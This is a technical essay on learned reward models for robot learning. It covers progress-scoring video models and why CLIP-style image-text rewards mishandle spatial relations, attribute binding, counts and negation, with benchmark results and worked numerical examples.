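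On the door, however, no loss got above 15 with the cameras combined, and the triplet loss did slightly worse than no tuning. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that multi-step tasks need other methods, but that can't be the full explanation, since the drawer also has to be reached and then pulled, and it went well. The triplet loss still ordered 65% of the pairs from clumsy door attempts correctly. Perhaps the encoder had mainly learned to give high scores when the gripper is near the handle, which would help with random movements but not with the later part of an expert's attempt. Roy and colleagues trained no agents, so it's unclear how useful a pairwise accuracy of 69% is in practice.

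### Ranking videos, with a success reward in reserve

Alakuijala and colleagues applied the same idea to video and did train agents. Their model takes 12 frames from the attempt so far, encodes each with a fine-tuned CLIP encoder, and passes them together with the caption to a further network that outputs a score. Its loss has a contrastive part, like CLIP's, and a ranking part. If $v_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$ and $c$ is the caption, the ranking part for one successful video is

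$$\sum_t \max\left(0,\; S(v_{1:t}, c) - S(v_{1:t+1}, c)\right)$$

This term penalises every drop in the score. Unlike the triplet loss, it has no margin, so a score that stays flat for the whole video isn't penalised. Only the contrastive part can push the score up, and it uses videos of failed attempts as extra negative examples.

On the test with different objects in the same scene, the ranking part raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%. The test has only 19 cases, so the gain is fewer than two cases on average. The gain also has more to do with reaching for the right object than with finishing the task.

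Alakuijala and colleagues trained agents on 25 Meta-World tasks and measured their success after the amount of training an agent needs to solve each task with the hand-written reward. Agents with only a sparse success reward succeeded 58% of the time. Adding the learned score raised this to 78% when the model was trained on videos of the same tasks, and to 63% when it was trained only on videos of other robots in real laboratories. On six tasks left out of the model's training, agents succeeded 41% of the time without the score and 72% with it, with a standard error of about ten points.

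These gains are evidence that a score trained on progress helps guide an agent toward its goal. But every one of these agents also received the simulator's own success reward, with a weight of 50 compared with 1 for the learned score. Alakuijala and colleagues chose the weights so that success would override the intermediate scores. This reward is the large bonus from the drawer example. It removes most of the incentive to linger near completion, but a real robot has no simulator to provide it.

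### Showing the model unfinished work

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them sees very few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used successful videos to create examples of failure. They cut the videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction, so a video of a robot closing a drawer might stop with the drawer half closed. They also paired complete videos with instructions for other tasks.

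Each video got a mark from 1 to 5. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means a single minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. A second model removed examples whose mark didn't fit the video. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model, to predict the marks.

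On 2,831 test videos with human-checked labels, the larger model had an average error of 0.665 marks, down from 0.892 before fine-tuning. It narrowly beat GPT-5 mini, at 0.691, but newer general-purpose models may well do better. An average error of two thirds of a mark is still large, because nearly finished and finished work are only one mark apart.

To see what the shortened videos contributed, Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without them. The last column covers only RoboArena, a set of real robot attempts with natural failures and scores from human evaluators.

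| Training data | Average error, all videos | Average error, natural attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

In the table, shortened videos improve the model almost entirely on test videos made by the same procedure, with no clear benefit on natural failures. This is narrower than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that shortened videos make the model more robust. A shortened demonstration shows a skilled robot interrupted halfway, while a robot in training drops things, pushes them out of reach or hovers. RoboArena covers only one type of robot, though, so shortened videos might still help with natural failures on other types.

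The model was good enough to train a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues started from a policy learned from demonstrations, gave it one reward at the end of each episode, and reported success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Place a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
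| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Because the reward comes only once, at the end, the robot gains nothing by waiting along the way. It can still get a 4 for stopping just short of the goal, and the model may wrongly score that as a 5. The gap between the model and the human judge is clear on the monkey task but only two trials on the drawer task.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, agents learned markedly more slowly when the reward model was trained to judge only whether the task had succeeded than when it was trained to give partial credit for progress. Partial credit is therefore useful, even though it rewards unfinished work. Lee and colleagues limited their claims to short tasks and left longer ones with several stages to future work.

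### Comparing good attempts with bad ones

A successful demonstration can get progress labels automatically. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame $t$ of $T$ with the progress $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as half done. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, since the robot may get close, drop the object and start again. But it's easy to rank a failed attempt below a successful one, and *Robometer* uses this comparison in training.

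Their model, also based on Qwen3-VL, takes two videos and outputs a number $z$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is its estimate of the probability that the first video does the task better. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ if the first video is better, and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ otherwise. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, some contain the right task and a different one, and some contain a demonstration and a copy that runs partly backwards, undoing progress. The model also learns to predict progress and success for each frame.

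Liang and colleagues then tested versions of the model on robots and scenes that were new to it. Their value-order correlation uses the scores themselves instead of ranks. The second column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model puts failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order and about 0 when the order is random. The last column is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

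| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts | Success minus failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a rising score isn't enough. The progress-only model tracked successful demonstrations almost perfectly, but it gave failures nearly the same final reward as successes. Adding comparisons and failed attempts quadrupled the difference, while the value-order correlation hardly changed. Some failures deserve partial credit, so the difference shouldn't be 1, but the progress-only model's difference of 0.08 gives an agent very little incentive to succeed.

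The better separation carried over to a real robot arm. With the full model as the reward, success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70%, while the RoboReward model brought no improvement. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the bowl task to the RoboReward model often giving the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

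Progress training still leaves an incentive to loiter. Suppose a nearly finished frame scores 0.95 and a finished one 1.00, and the agent collects this score at every step. In the 100-step example, waiting earns 76, while finishing earns 79.75 if the episode continues but only 5.75 if success ends the episode. Liang and colleagues ended episodes when the model predicted success, and their robot still learned to finish, possibly because its starting policy came from human demonstrations and so seldom stopped just short of the goal.

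The training labels are also least reliable just before completion. The extended version of *Robometer* (2026) explains that success training leaves out frames close to completion because they are often visually ambiguous. To set the point of completion, the researchers looked at ten videos from each dataset and chose a cut-off, as a fraction of video length, by which the task was done in about nine of them. They then applied that cut-off to the whole dataset. In the tenth video, some unfinished frames therefore count as finished. This is a sensible way to label a million videos, but it makes the model least dependable just before completion, where an agent that stops short would stay.

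Stalled attempts are a good test of this weakness. Liang and colleagues tested whether the model could spot failures in 100 attempts by a real robot arm, 70 of which had failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. The model's F1 score, which is 1 when a model catches every failure and raises no false alarms, averaged 0.81 but was only 0.58 for folding a towel. The smaller RoboReward model averaged 0.74.

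More varied failures in the training data might help. *DenseReward* (2026) argues that reward models are still trained mainly on successful demonstrations and on too few kinds of failure. Liang and colleagues deliberately included many failed attempts but still expect their model to miss rare failures. Some failures are also invisible at first. A gripper with a weak hold on a cup can look the same as one with a firm hold, so the model would reward both equally until the cup slips.

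## Why are relations between objects lost in the score?

Suppose a robot has to put a red cube on a blue cube, but it puts the blue one on the red one. An image of the finished stack clearly shows the mistake, but an image-text matching reward may be as high for this stack as for the correct one. A deliberately simple encoder shows how this can happen.

### Adding up words loses their order

Suppose the text encoder has one fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$ for each word and adds them up to get the vector of a sentence. Then

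$$\mathbf{g}(\text{red cube on blue cube}) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{cube}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{on}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{cube}}$$

"Blue cube on red cube" has the same five terms as "red cube on blue cube" in a different order, so the sums are equal and every image gets the same score with both sentences. An agent therefore gets the same rewards whichever stack it should build, and a policy that always builds the same stack is wrong for one of the two goals.

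The same thing happens with *attribute binding*, which means connecting each property to the object it belongs to. Give the vectors four coordinates, for red, blue, cube and sphere, and ignore the word "and":

- "red cube and blue sphere" is (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- "blue cube and red sphere" is (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Researchers call such an encoder a *bag of words*. An image encoder can have the same defect. If a picture's vector is the sum of the colours and shapes in it, the two scenes get the same vector, and any sentence scores the same against both, however well the text encoder handles grammar.

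To tell the scenes apart, an encoder has to represent combinations as well as parts, and there are far more combinations. Ten colours and 100 kinds of object are only 110 parts, but they combine into 1,000 coloured objects and about a million ordered pairs of the form "this on that".

### When is a small difference enough?

CLIP's text encoder uses word positions, so two sentences with the same words in a different order get somewhat different vectors. The reward is right only if that difference lines up with the difference between the images and is large enough.

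Take both sentences and a picture of each stack. Any four scores can be written in this form:

| Goal sentence | Picture: red on blue | Picture: blue on red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "red cube on blue cube" | $b + h + d + e$ | $b + h - d - e$ |
| "blue cube on red cube" | $b - h + d - e$ | $b - h - d + e$ |

Here $b$ is the average score, $h$ is an advantage of the first sentence with both pictures, and $d$ is an advantage of the first picture with both sentences. Only $e$ depends on whether sentence and picture match. A reward is used to compare pictures for the same sentence, which means comparing scores within a row. The matching picture scores higher in the first row if $d + e > 0$ and in the second if $e > d$, so it scores higher in both only if $e > |d|$.

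With invented values of $b = 0.285$, $h = 0$, $d = 0.01$ and $e = 0.004$, the scores are 0.299 and 0.271 in the first row and 0.291 and 0.279 in the second. The picture of red on blue scores higher in both rows. The encoder registers the relation, but some other property of that picture, such as the lighting or the visible area of red, affects the score more.

For vectors of length one, $e$ also has a simple formula. If $\mathbf{g}_1, \mathbf{g}_2$ are the sentence vectors and $\mathbf{x}_1, \mathbf{x}_2$ the image vectors,

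$$4e = (\mathbf{g}_1 - \mathbf{g}_2) \cdot (\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2)$$

So $e$ is zero if the text encoder gives both sentences the same vector, or if the image encoder gives both pictures the same vector. It is also zero if both encoders give different vectors, but the difference between the text vectors is at right angles to the difference between the image vectors.

### Tests that swap the words

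For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four expert annotators put together 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, like "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model passes the image test on an example if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image, which is the condition $e > |d|$. It passes the text test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption, and the group test if it passes both.

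| | Text test (%) | Image test (%) | Group test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image test is the one that resembles a reward, and CLIP did much worse on it than the 25% that random scores would achieve. None of the other models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached 25% either. The most likely reason is that one image often scored higher with both captions. This happens half the time with random scores, but almost always with a model that has a strong general preference for one image. CLIP passed the image test on none of the examples whose two images came from the same photo series, with similar people, background and lighting. There are few such examples, but they look more like the frames from an agent's camera than the rest of the collection does.

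Some of these failures are not about relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. Even the human raters passed the image test on only 41% of the examples that depended on the preferred reading of an idiomatic or ambiguous caption.

Later that year, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger and more uniform test in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They cropped photographs with labelled objects to the two objects of interest and paired each crop with a correct and a swapped caption. The relation part has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute part has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the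 crouched door". Guessing between the two captions would score 50% on average. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes.

These photographs still reflect what people happen to photograph, and dogs are more often under tables than on them. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, therefore used a tripod to take 820 pictures of their own, in sets of four. Half the sets show an object on, under, left of and right of a piece of furniture. The others show one object in front of, behind, left of and right of another on a black tabletop. Within a set, little changes except the object's position. The pictures resemble what a robot's camera would see in a placing task.

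A model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing gets 25%. The smaller of two CLIP models got 31.0%, and the larger got 26.1%. Humans got 100%. The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about images, got 47.8%.

Kamath and colleagues also tested image vectors alone. They took the vector of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If the change from "under" to "on" were the same for both objects, the result should be closest to a bowl on the table. Across four CLIP variants, the correct picture was the closest of the four bowl pictures only 9% of the time. When the same objects differed in colour instead of position, the correct picture was closest 61% of the time. So the image encoders represent colour fairly consistently across objects, while the change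 from "under" to "on" seems to differ between a mug and a bowl. But each colour picture had only one recoloured object, so the 61% is weak evidence about scenes where two objects could swap colours.

### Passing the test without seeing the picture

A reader can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that read only the captions, one rating how plausible a sentence is and the other how grammatical. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, including the one by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

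Their replacement uses a language model to write wrong captions that sound natural, followed by a human check that each caption is wrong. They then measured how strongly the text-only models favoured the right caption in each example, and discarded examples until every preference for the right caption was balanced by an equally strong preference for a wrong one. On the remaining 7,512 examples, the text-only models score about 50%, the same as random guessing.

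CLIP models do well on this benchmark when the wrong caption mentions an object that isn't in the picture, with the best reaching 97%. When the wrong caption swaps two objects, the 17 models range from 51% to 67%, and when it swaps two attributes, they range from 50% to 75%. Humans get at least 99% on both. Size helps more with swapped attributes than with swapped objects. A model with 2.5 billion parameters got 75% on swapped attributes, compared with 64% for OpenAI's 151-million-parameter CLIP, but the two scored about the same on swapped objects, at 62% and 61%.

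Hsieh and colleagues' objection is serious for benchmarks with one picture and two captions, where the wrong caption is always the odd-sounding one. It doesn't affect *Winoground*, in which each caption is right for one of the two images, so a model that ignored the images would fail every example. Kamath and colleagues' photographs are balanced too, since each preposition is right equally often.

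A bias towards plausible sentences doesn't harm a reward, because the goal sentence never changes during training. In the table of four scores, this bias is part of $h$, which cancels when the agent compares two pictures. The harmful bias is $d$, which a benchmark that compares captions for one picture doesn't measure. Good results on such a benchmark therefore don't guarantee a good reward. CLIP's text and image results on *Winoground* show how much a model's ability to choose the right caption can differ from its ability to choose the right picture.

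### Does training ever require word order?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to the training task. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard datasets and measured how well models could match captions to images. Most models lost little accuracy, and the same was true when they instead cut each image into nine patches and shuffled those. Because contrastive training consists of matching, these results support the earlier cup-and-saucer argument.

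Training captions also rarely describe spatial relations. When Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection used to train several CLIP-style models, they found common spatial prepositions in only about 0.2% of the captions. Many of those were of little use. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture, and a reader can guess that a house is above the water without seeing the photograph.

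This explains why an encoder might never learn relations, but not which part of a trained model is at fault. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected the text encoder, partly because image generators built on CLIP's text encoder often get relations wrong. Imagen, which encodes the prompt with an ordinary language model, did better on tests of composition. This evidence is indirect because the generators also differ in many other ways.

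### Colours survive in each encoder

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) provides more direct evidence using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a frozen vector and predict one fact from it. For example, one probe was trained to predict the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and another object. It was then tested on scenes with combinations of colour and shape that were missing from its training data.

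The probes picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% of the time from text vectors. Yet CLIP was right only 50% to 58% of the time when choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, on the same kind of scene. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that both encoders store the binding, but in ways that don't correspond. In the formula, both differences are large but nearly at right angles.

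A control experiment makes the probe results somewhat less striking. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to detect colours without linking them to objects, and probes still scored 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. Linear probes can evidently recover a good deal of binding from encoders that weren't trained to store it. The image probes' scores also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

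The repair is better evidence than the probes. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders frozen and multiplied the text vector by a matrix $A$, so the score became

$$S(\mathbf{g}, \mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot A\mathbf{g}$$

Training $A$ on correct captions and captions with swapped attributes raised accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape from 58% to 95%. A matrix can only rearrange what the text vector already contains, so the information must have been in the vector before training. On the swapped captions of *SugarCrepe*, which describe real photographs, the gain was smaller, from 62% to 74%.

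The experiments are mainly about attributes. For spatial relations, the 9% result on mugs and bowls suggests that the image vectors are part of the problem. It doesn't prove that the information is missing, because an encoder could store "on" differently for each object. Accuracy also depends on wording. Two CLIP models trained on LAION scored 52% when identifying which of two objects was "behind" the other, and 67% when the captions used "in the background", a phrase far more common in their training data. Kamath and colleagues found no other spatial phrase that was as common, so rewording is unlikely to help with "under" or "left of".

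### Is one vector too little?

A more pessimistic explanation is that no training could fix the problem. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a shared space of unit vectors, compared by cosine similarity, can't represent objects correctly while also representing attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

1. The vector of a picture with a cube and a sphere should be close to the vectors of a cube alone and a sphere alone, and far from those of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, rescaled to length one.
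2. Making an object red should move its vector only slightly, and towards the vector of the word "red". Suppose the shift is the same for cubes and spheres. Then the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is the sum of a cube, a sphere, a red shift and a blue shift, and so is the picture with the colours swapped.

This is the same bag-of-words sum, this time derived from the requirement of good object recognition. Kang and colleagues call the exact form of the shift in step 2 a "strong assumption", but argue that the result still holds when they add random noise to the shift.

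Step 1 seems to me the weaker one, because it demands more than recognising objects requires. The picture only has to match "cube" better than "dog", not sit in the best possible position. Suppose the summed vector scores 0.70 with "cube" and 0 with "dog", and we add a component of length 0.1 in an unused direction, pointing one way for one colour arrangement and the opposite way for the other. After rescaling, the score with "cube" is still about 0.697, and the two pictures now have different vectors. If the sentence vectors have matching components, $e$ is positive. So the argument shows that the best space for recognising objects loses binding, not that every shared space must.

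The 95% result supports the same conclusion. The matrix $A$ re-projects CLIP's vectors and worked for colours in simple scenes, although Kang and colleagues say that re-projection can't provide the missing properties. A space could still be too small to represent millions of arrangements.

Their practical proposal is more persuasive than the proof. Before CLIP produces its final vectors, it has a vector for each patch of the image and each piece of the sentence. Kang and colleagues compare every patch with every piece of text and feed the grid of similarities to a small network, which outputs the score. On Kamath and colleagues' photographs this got 63.7%, against 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on. A patch's position in the grid shows where it is in the image, which a single similarity number can't show. But the network also trained on hard negatives and used special fixed vectors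 for words like "left", so the improvement can't be attributed to the grid alone.

Misaligned encoders are the best-supported explanation for the failures on swapped colours. The cause is less clear for spatial relations, and a reward designer can't assume that a simple linear correction will fix them.

### What do hard negatives repair?

If the training task is too easy, the obvious remedy is to make it harder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a swapped version of every caption in the batch and called the result NegCLIP. Write $c'_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and the swapped version of caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ becomes

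$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau) + \sum_{j} \exp(c'_{ij}/\tau)}$$

A bag-of-words encoder has $c'_{ii} = c_{ii}$, so the fraction can't exceed one half and the loss can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The same encoder could bring the original loss close to zero.

The table compares CLIP with NegCLIP on several tests. The third row is Hsieh and colleagues' reconstruction of the older style of benchmark.

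| Test | CLIP (%) | NegCLIP (%) | Guessing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relations (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 63 | 81 | 50 |
| Attributes (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 62 | 71 | 50 |
| Swapped words, older style | 71.6 | 94.4 | 50 |
| Swapped words, *SugarCrepe* | 63.3 | 75.3 | 50 |
| Photographs by Kamath and colleagues | 31.0 | 34.4 | 25 |

The gains are smaller on tests that are harder to pass by other means. Even the 12-point gain on *SugarCrepe* overstates the effect of the hard negatives, because fine-tuning on the same photographs without them already raised the score to 70.8%. Scores stayed almost the same on the controlled photographs, the closest test here to a placing task.

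Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 4 million captions with prepositions, adding copies with the preposition reversed. The model learned to narrow the choice to the true caption and its reversed copy, but it couldn't consistently learn which of the two was right. More data and larger models didn't help. The researchers suggest that the model needs a different design or denser supervision, such as labelled boxes around objects.

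The side effects of training with hard negatives depend on how narrow the training is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no substantial loss on five standard classification and retrieval tasks. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes, its score rose from 50.8% to 56.9% on short spatial captions but fell from 60.2% to 50.0% on the longer swapped-object captions of *SugarCrepe*. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues trained a model on spatial captions for ordinary photographs, and it gained about 15 points on that kind of photograph but lost 4 on their own photographs.

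Swapped captions are also of limited use for a reward because they train the encoder to compare two sentences for one picture, which can raise $e$ but does little to reduce $d$. Reducing $d$ requires pairs of pictures that differ only in how their objects are arranged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added similar-looking images to each batch, but these were other photographs from the collection. A robot simulator could produce any number of pairs that differ only in arrangement.

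More recent encoders aren't necessarily better. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, scored 26.0% on the controlled photographs and 48.4% on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test, both about chance. All the encoders in that comparison date from before 2025, so it doesn't show whether SigLIP2 and other newer encoders have improved.

### Rewarding the wrong stack

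None of these benchmarks involved training an agent, but we can use the table of four scores to work out what an agent would gain from a relational error. If $d$ and $e$ are both zero, the two stacks earn the same reward, and the agent will build whichever is easier. If $|d|$ is larger than $e$, the agent will tend to build the same stack for both goals. The matching score then rises during training as it would for a successful agent, because stacked cubes may well match either sentence better than separate cubes do.

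Ranking the stacks correctly may not be enough if the gap between their scores is small, as with the nearly open drawer. Suppose the goal is red on blue, and the scores are 0.24 with the cubes apart, 0.29 for the wrong stack and 0.295 for the right one (invented numbers). A robot faces the wrong stack with 50 steps left and needs 10 of them to take it apart and rebuild it. Leaving it alone earns 50 × 0.29 = 14.5, while rebuilding earns 10 × 0.24 + 40 × 0.295 = 14.2. The right stack would have to score above 0.3025 for rebuilding to earn more, so an agent that has learned to build the wrong stack has little incentive to explore alternatives.

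One possible remedy is to subtract the score of the swapped sentence. The right stack then scores $2h + 2e$ and the wrong one $2h - 2e$. The picture's general advantage $d$ cancels, so any positive $e$ gives the correct ranking. A reward based on a list of alternative goals, like the one described earlier, can have a similar effect if the list includes the swapped sentence. But subtraction also removes most of the reward for stacking the cubes at all, so the experimenter would have to add some of the plain score back. If $e$ is zero or negative, as CLIP's near-chance results suggest it often is, subtraction won't rank the right stack higher.

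Many instructions that mention a relation don't require the encoder to track which object has which role. For "the cube is in the bowl", an encoder that registers only a cube, a bowl and "in" may be good enough, because the robot can't put the bowl in the cube. The risk of rewarding the wrong arrangement is greatest when the agent can reach the swapped arrangement about as easily as the right one, as with two cubes of the same size. An experimenter can check for this before training by photographing both arrangements in several places on the table and scoring each photo against both the instruction and its swapped version.

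A goal sentence that uses "left of" or "right of" may be as ambiguous as the captions CLIP learned from. If the camera faces the robot, the robot's left is on the right of the picture.

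## Why do counts and negated goals fail?

Image-text matching rewards handle counts and negated goals badly, even though a photograph shows how many apples are in a bowl, or that a table has no cup on it, as clearly as it shows which cube is on top of a stack. The problem again starts with what people write in captions.

### Captions seldom force an encoder to count

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) gives two reasons why contrastive training doesn't teach counting. First, people tend to write "a group of" or "many" instead of the number when there are more than about six objects. Second, even when a caption includes a number, as in "five dogs in a yard", the encoder can usually ignore the "five", just as it could ignore the colours of the cup and saucer.

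Captions with exact counts quickly become rarer as the number grows. Paiss and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for captions that spell out a number, and kept those where an object detector found that many objects of one kind. This left over 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found counting words in 8.8% of captions in the larger LAION-2B. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% of all captions give a count that the image shows.

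That is still tens of millions of captions, so *CountVideoBench* (2026) probably exaggerates when it says such data supply "essentially no supervision for cardinality". But most of the numbers are small, so examples of larger counts are still rare.

### Training on wrong numbers

Paiss and colleagues measured counting with CountBench, a set of 540 images they built, with 60 for each number from two to ten. A model scores each image against nine captions that differ only in the number, so random guessing is right 11% of the time.

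They then fine-tuned CLIP and a similar encoder, BASIC, on about 200,000 images with verified counts. Each image came with its true caption and a false one with a different number. If $s$ is the image's similarity to the true caption and $s'$ its similarity to the false one, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{count}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s)}{\exp(s) + \exp(s')}$$

As with NegCLIP's swapped captions, an encoder that ignores the difference can't get this loss below $\log 2$. The table shows accuracy on CountBench.

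| Training | CLIP (%) | BASIC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original encoder | 31.7 | 18.0 |
| More ordinary web data | 32.9 | 22.8 |
| Verified counts, ordinary loss | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Unverified numbers, counting loss | 49.8 | 28.7 |
| Verified counts, counting loss | 75.9 | 69.0 |

The new loss and the verified data were both necessary for the large gain. Numbers in captions often refer to ages, times or addresses, and treating them all as counts lowered CLIP's score by 26 points. Scale may also matter, since *CountCLIP* (2024) repeated the method with 2,000 counting images and batches of five, and accuracy rose from 27.5% to 28.9% at best.

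Kamath and colleagues report higher scores for encoders without special training. They used CountBench images with shortened captions to test five sizes of OpenCLIP, a family of public CLIP-style encoders trained on LAION. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 64%, and the largest model wasn't the best. But the CountBench images also come from LAION, so the encoders may have seen them in training.

Researchers disagree about where the count gets lost. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, drew pictures with different numbers of circles and found that most of the nine CLIP models they tested gave them very similar vectors. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports that probes could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision encoders in generative models. Both findings can be true, because an early layer may contain a count that hardly affects the final vector, which is the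 only one an image-text matching reward uses.

### Why a fourth apple can raise the score

Suppose the goal is "put exactly three apples in the bowl" and the score has two parts, with values invented for this example. The first measures the general match with apples in a bowl and is 0.262 for two apples, 0.270 for three, 0.278 for four and 0.283 for five. The second is a bonus of 0.004 when the number is right. Three apples then score 0.274 and four score 0.278, so the agent gains by adding a fourth apple, and then a fifth, even though the encoder registers the number. The bonus would have to exceed 0.013 for three apples to score higher than five.

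The agent could also make the opposite error and stop at two apples if more would hide the bowl and lower the general match.

CountBench doesn't measure this directly, because it compares captions rather than images. Paiss and colleagues also searched for the images that best matched captions such as "a photo of six dogs". For numbers above three, the original CLIP often returned images with arbitrary numbers of objects, and often returned the same images for several numbers. The best matches for "nine hearts" included a picture of eleven hearts with a "9" printed on it. The researchers had no labels for these searches, so they give examples rather than an accuracy.

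One fix is to turn the CountBench test into the reward. The program scores the image of the bowl against nine captions, from "two apples" to "ten apples", and gives a reward of 1 only if "three apples" scores highest. A fourth apple's general advantage then roughly cancels out, as it does when a swapped sentence's score is subtracted. But the reward now depends directly on CountBench accuracy, and even the fine-tuned CLIP is wrong on about a quarter of the images. Its average error over the whole test is 0.49, so its wrong answers are off by about two on average.

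It may be simpler to count the apples with an object detector instead of the encoder. Paiss and colleagues used a detector to verify the counts in their training data. Either method fails if one apple hides another.

### Captions seldom mention what is missing

A caption that doesn't mention a cup is poor evidence that the image has no cup. In a set of 500 densely labelled photographs, *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found that captions mentioned an average of 2.7 out of about 8 main objects. Captions explicitly say that something is absent much less often than they give counts. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B contain a negation that is true of the image.

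They also asked people to caption 100 photographs. Under the instructions used for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, 2 of the 100 captions contained a genuine negation. When the instructions asked for negations, 52 contained one. People can describe absences, but they normally have no reason to mention that a picture of a dog and a cat contains no parrots.

An encoder can therefore do well in training while nearly ignoring the word "no". *Not Just What's There* (2026) found that CLIP places sentences and their negations close together in its vector space. The vector for "a table with no cup" is then close to the vector for "a table with a cup", and so to those for images of tables with cups.

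### How CLIP does on "no" and "not"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which has 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical scans. In one of its two tasks, a model searches a collection using a query that includes a negation, such as "a beach with no people". In the other, the model chooses the right caption for an image from four that differ in what they describe as present or absent.

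On the four-caption task, CLIP's best result was 39% on COCO, where guessing gets 25%. On another photo collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right on 82% of questions where the correct caption was affirmative but only 3% where it was a negation.

A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, and a model ignoring the word "not" would explain it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the captions include "this image does not include a cat", which is true, and "this image does not include a dog", which is false. A model that ignores "not" would prefer the false caption because it mentions a dog.

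Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern in a different test. Each of their four captions denied that an object had some property, as in "a photo of a car that is not red". Three of the four properties did apply, so only one caption was true. The five OpenCLIP models scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, about half the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models and more training data hardly helped, and Alhamoud and colleagues found no gain from larger encoders or from SigLIP.

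### Does training on negated captions help?

Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of captions that mention absent objects. A language model wrote the captions, and an object detector checked that the objects were absent. In the table, search accuracy is the share of negated queries for which the right COCO image ranked in the top five.

| Fine-tuning data | Search with negation (%) | Four captions (%) |
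| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| The same images, original captions | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 57.8 | 47.3 |
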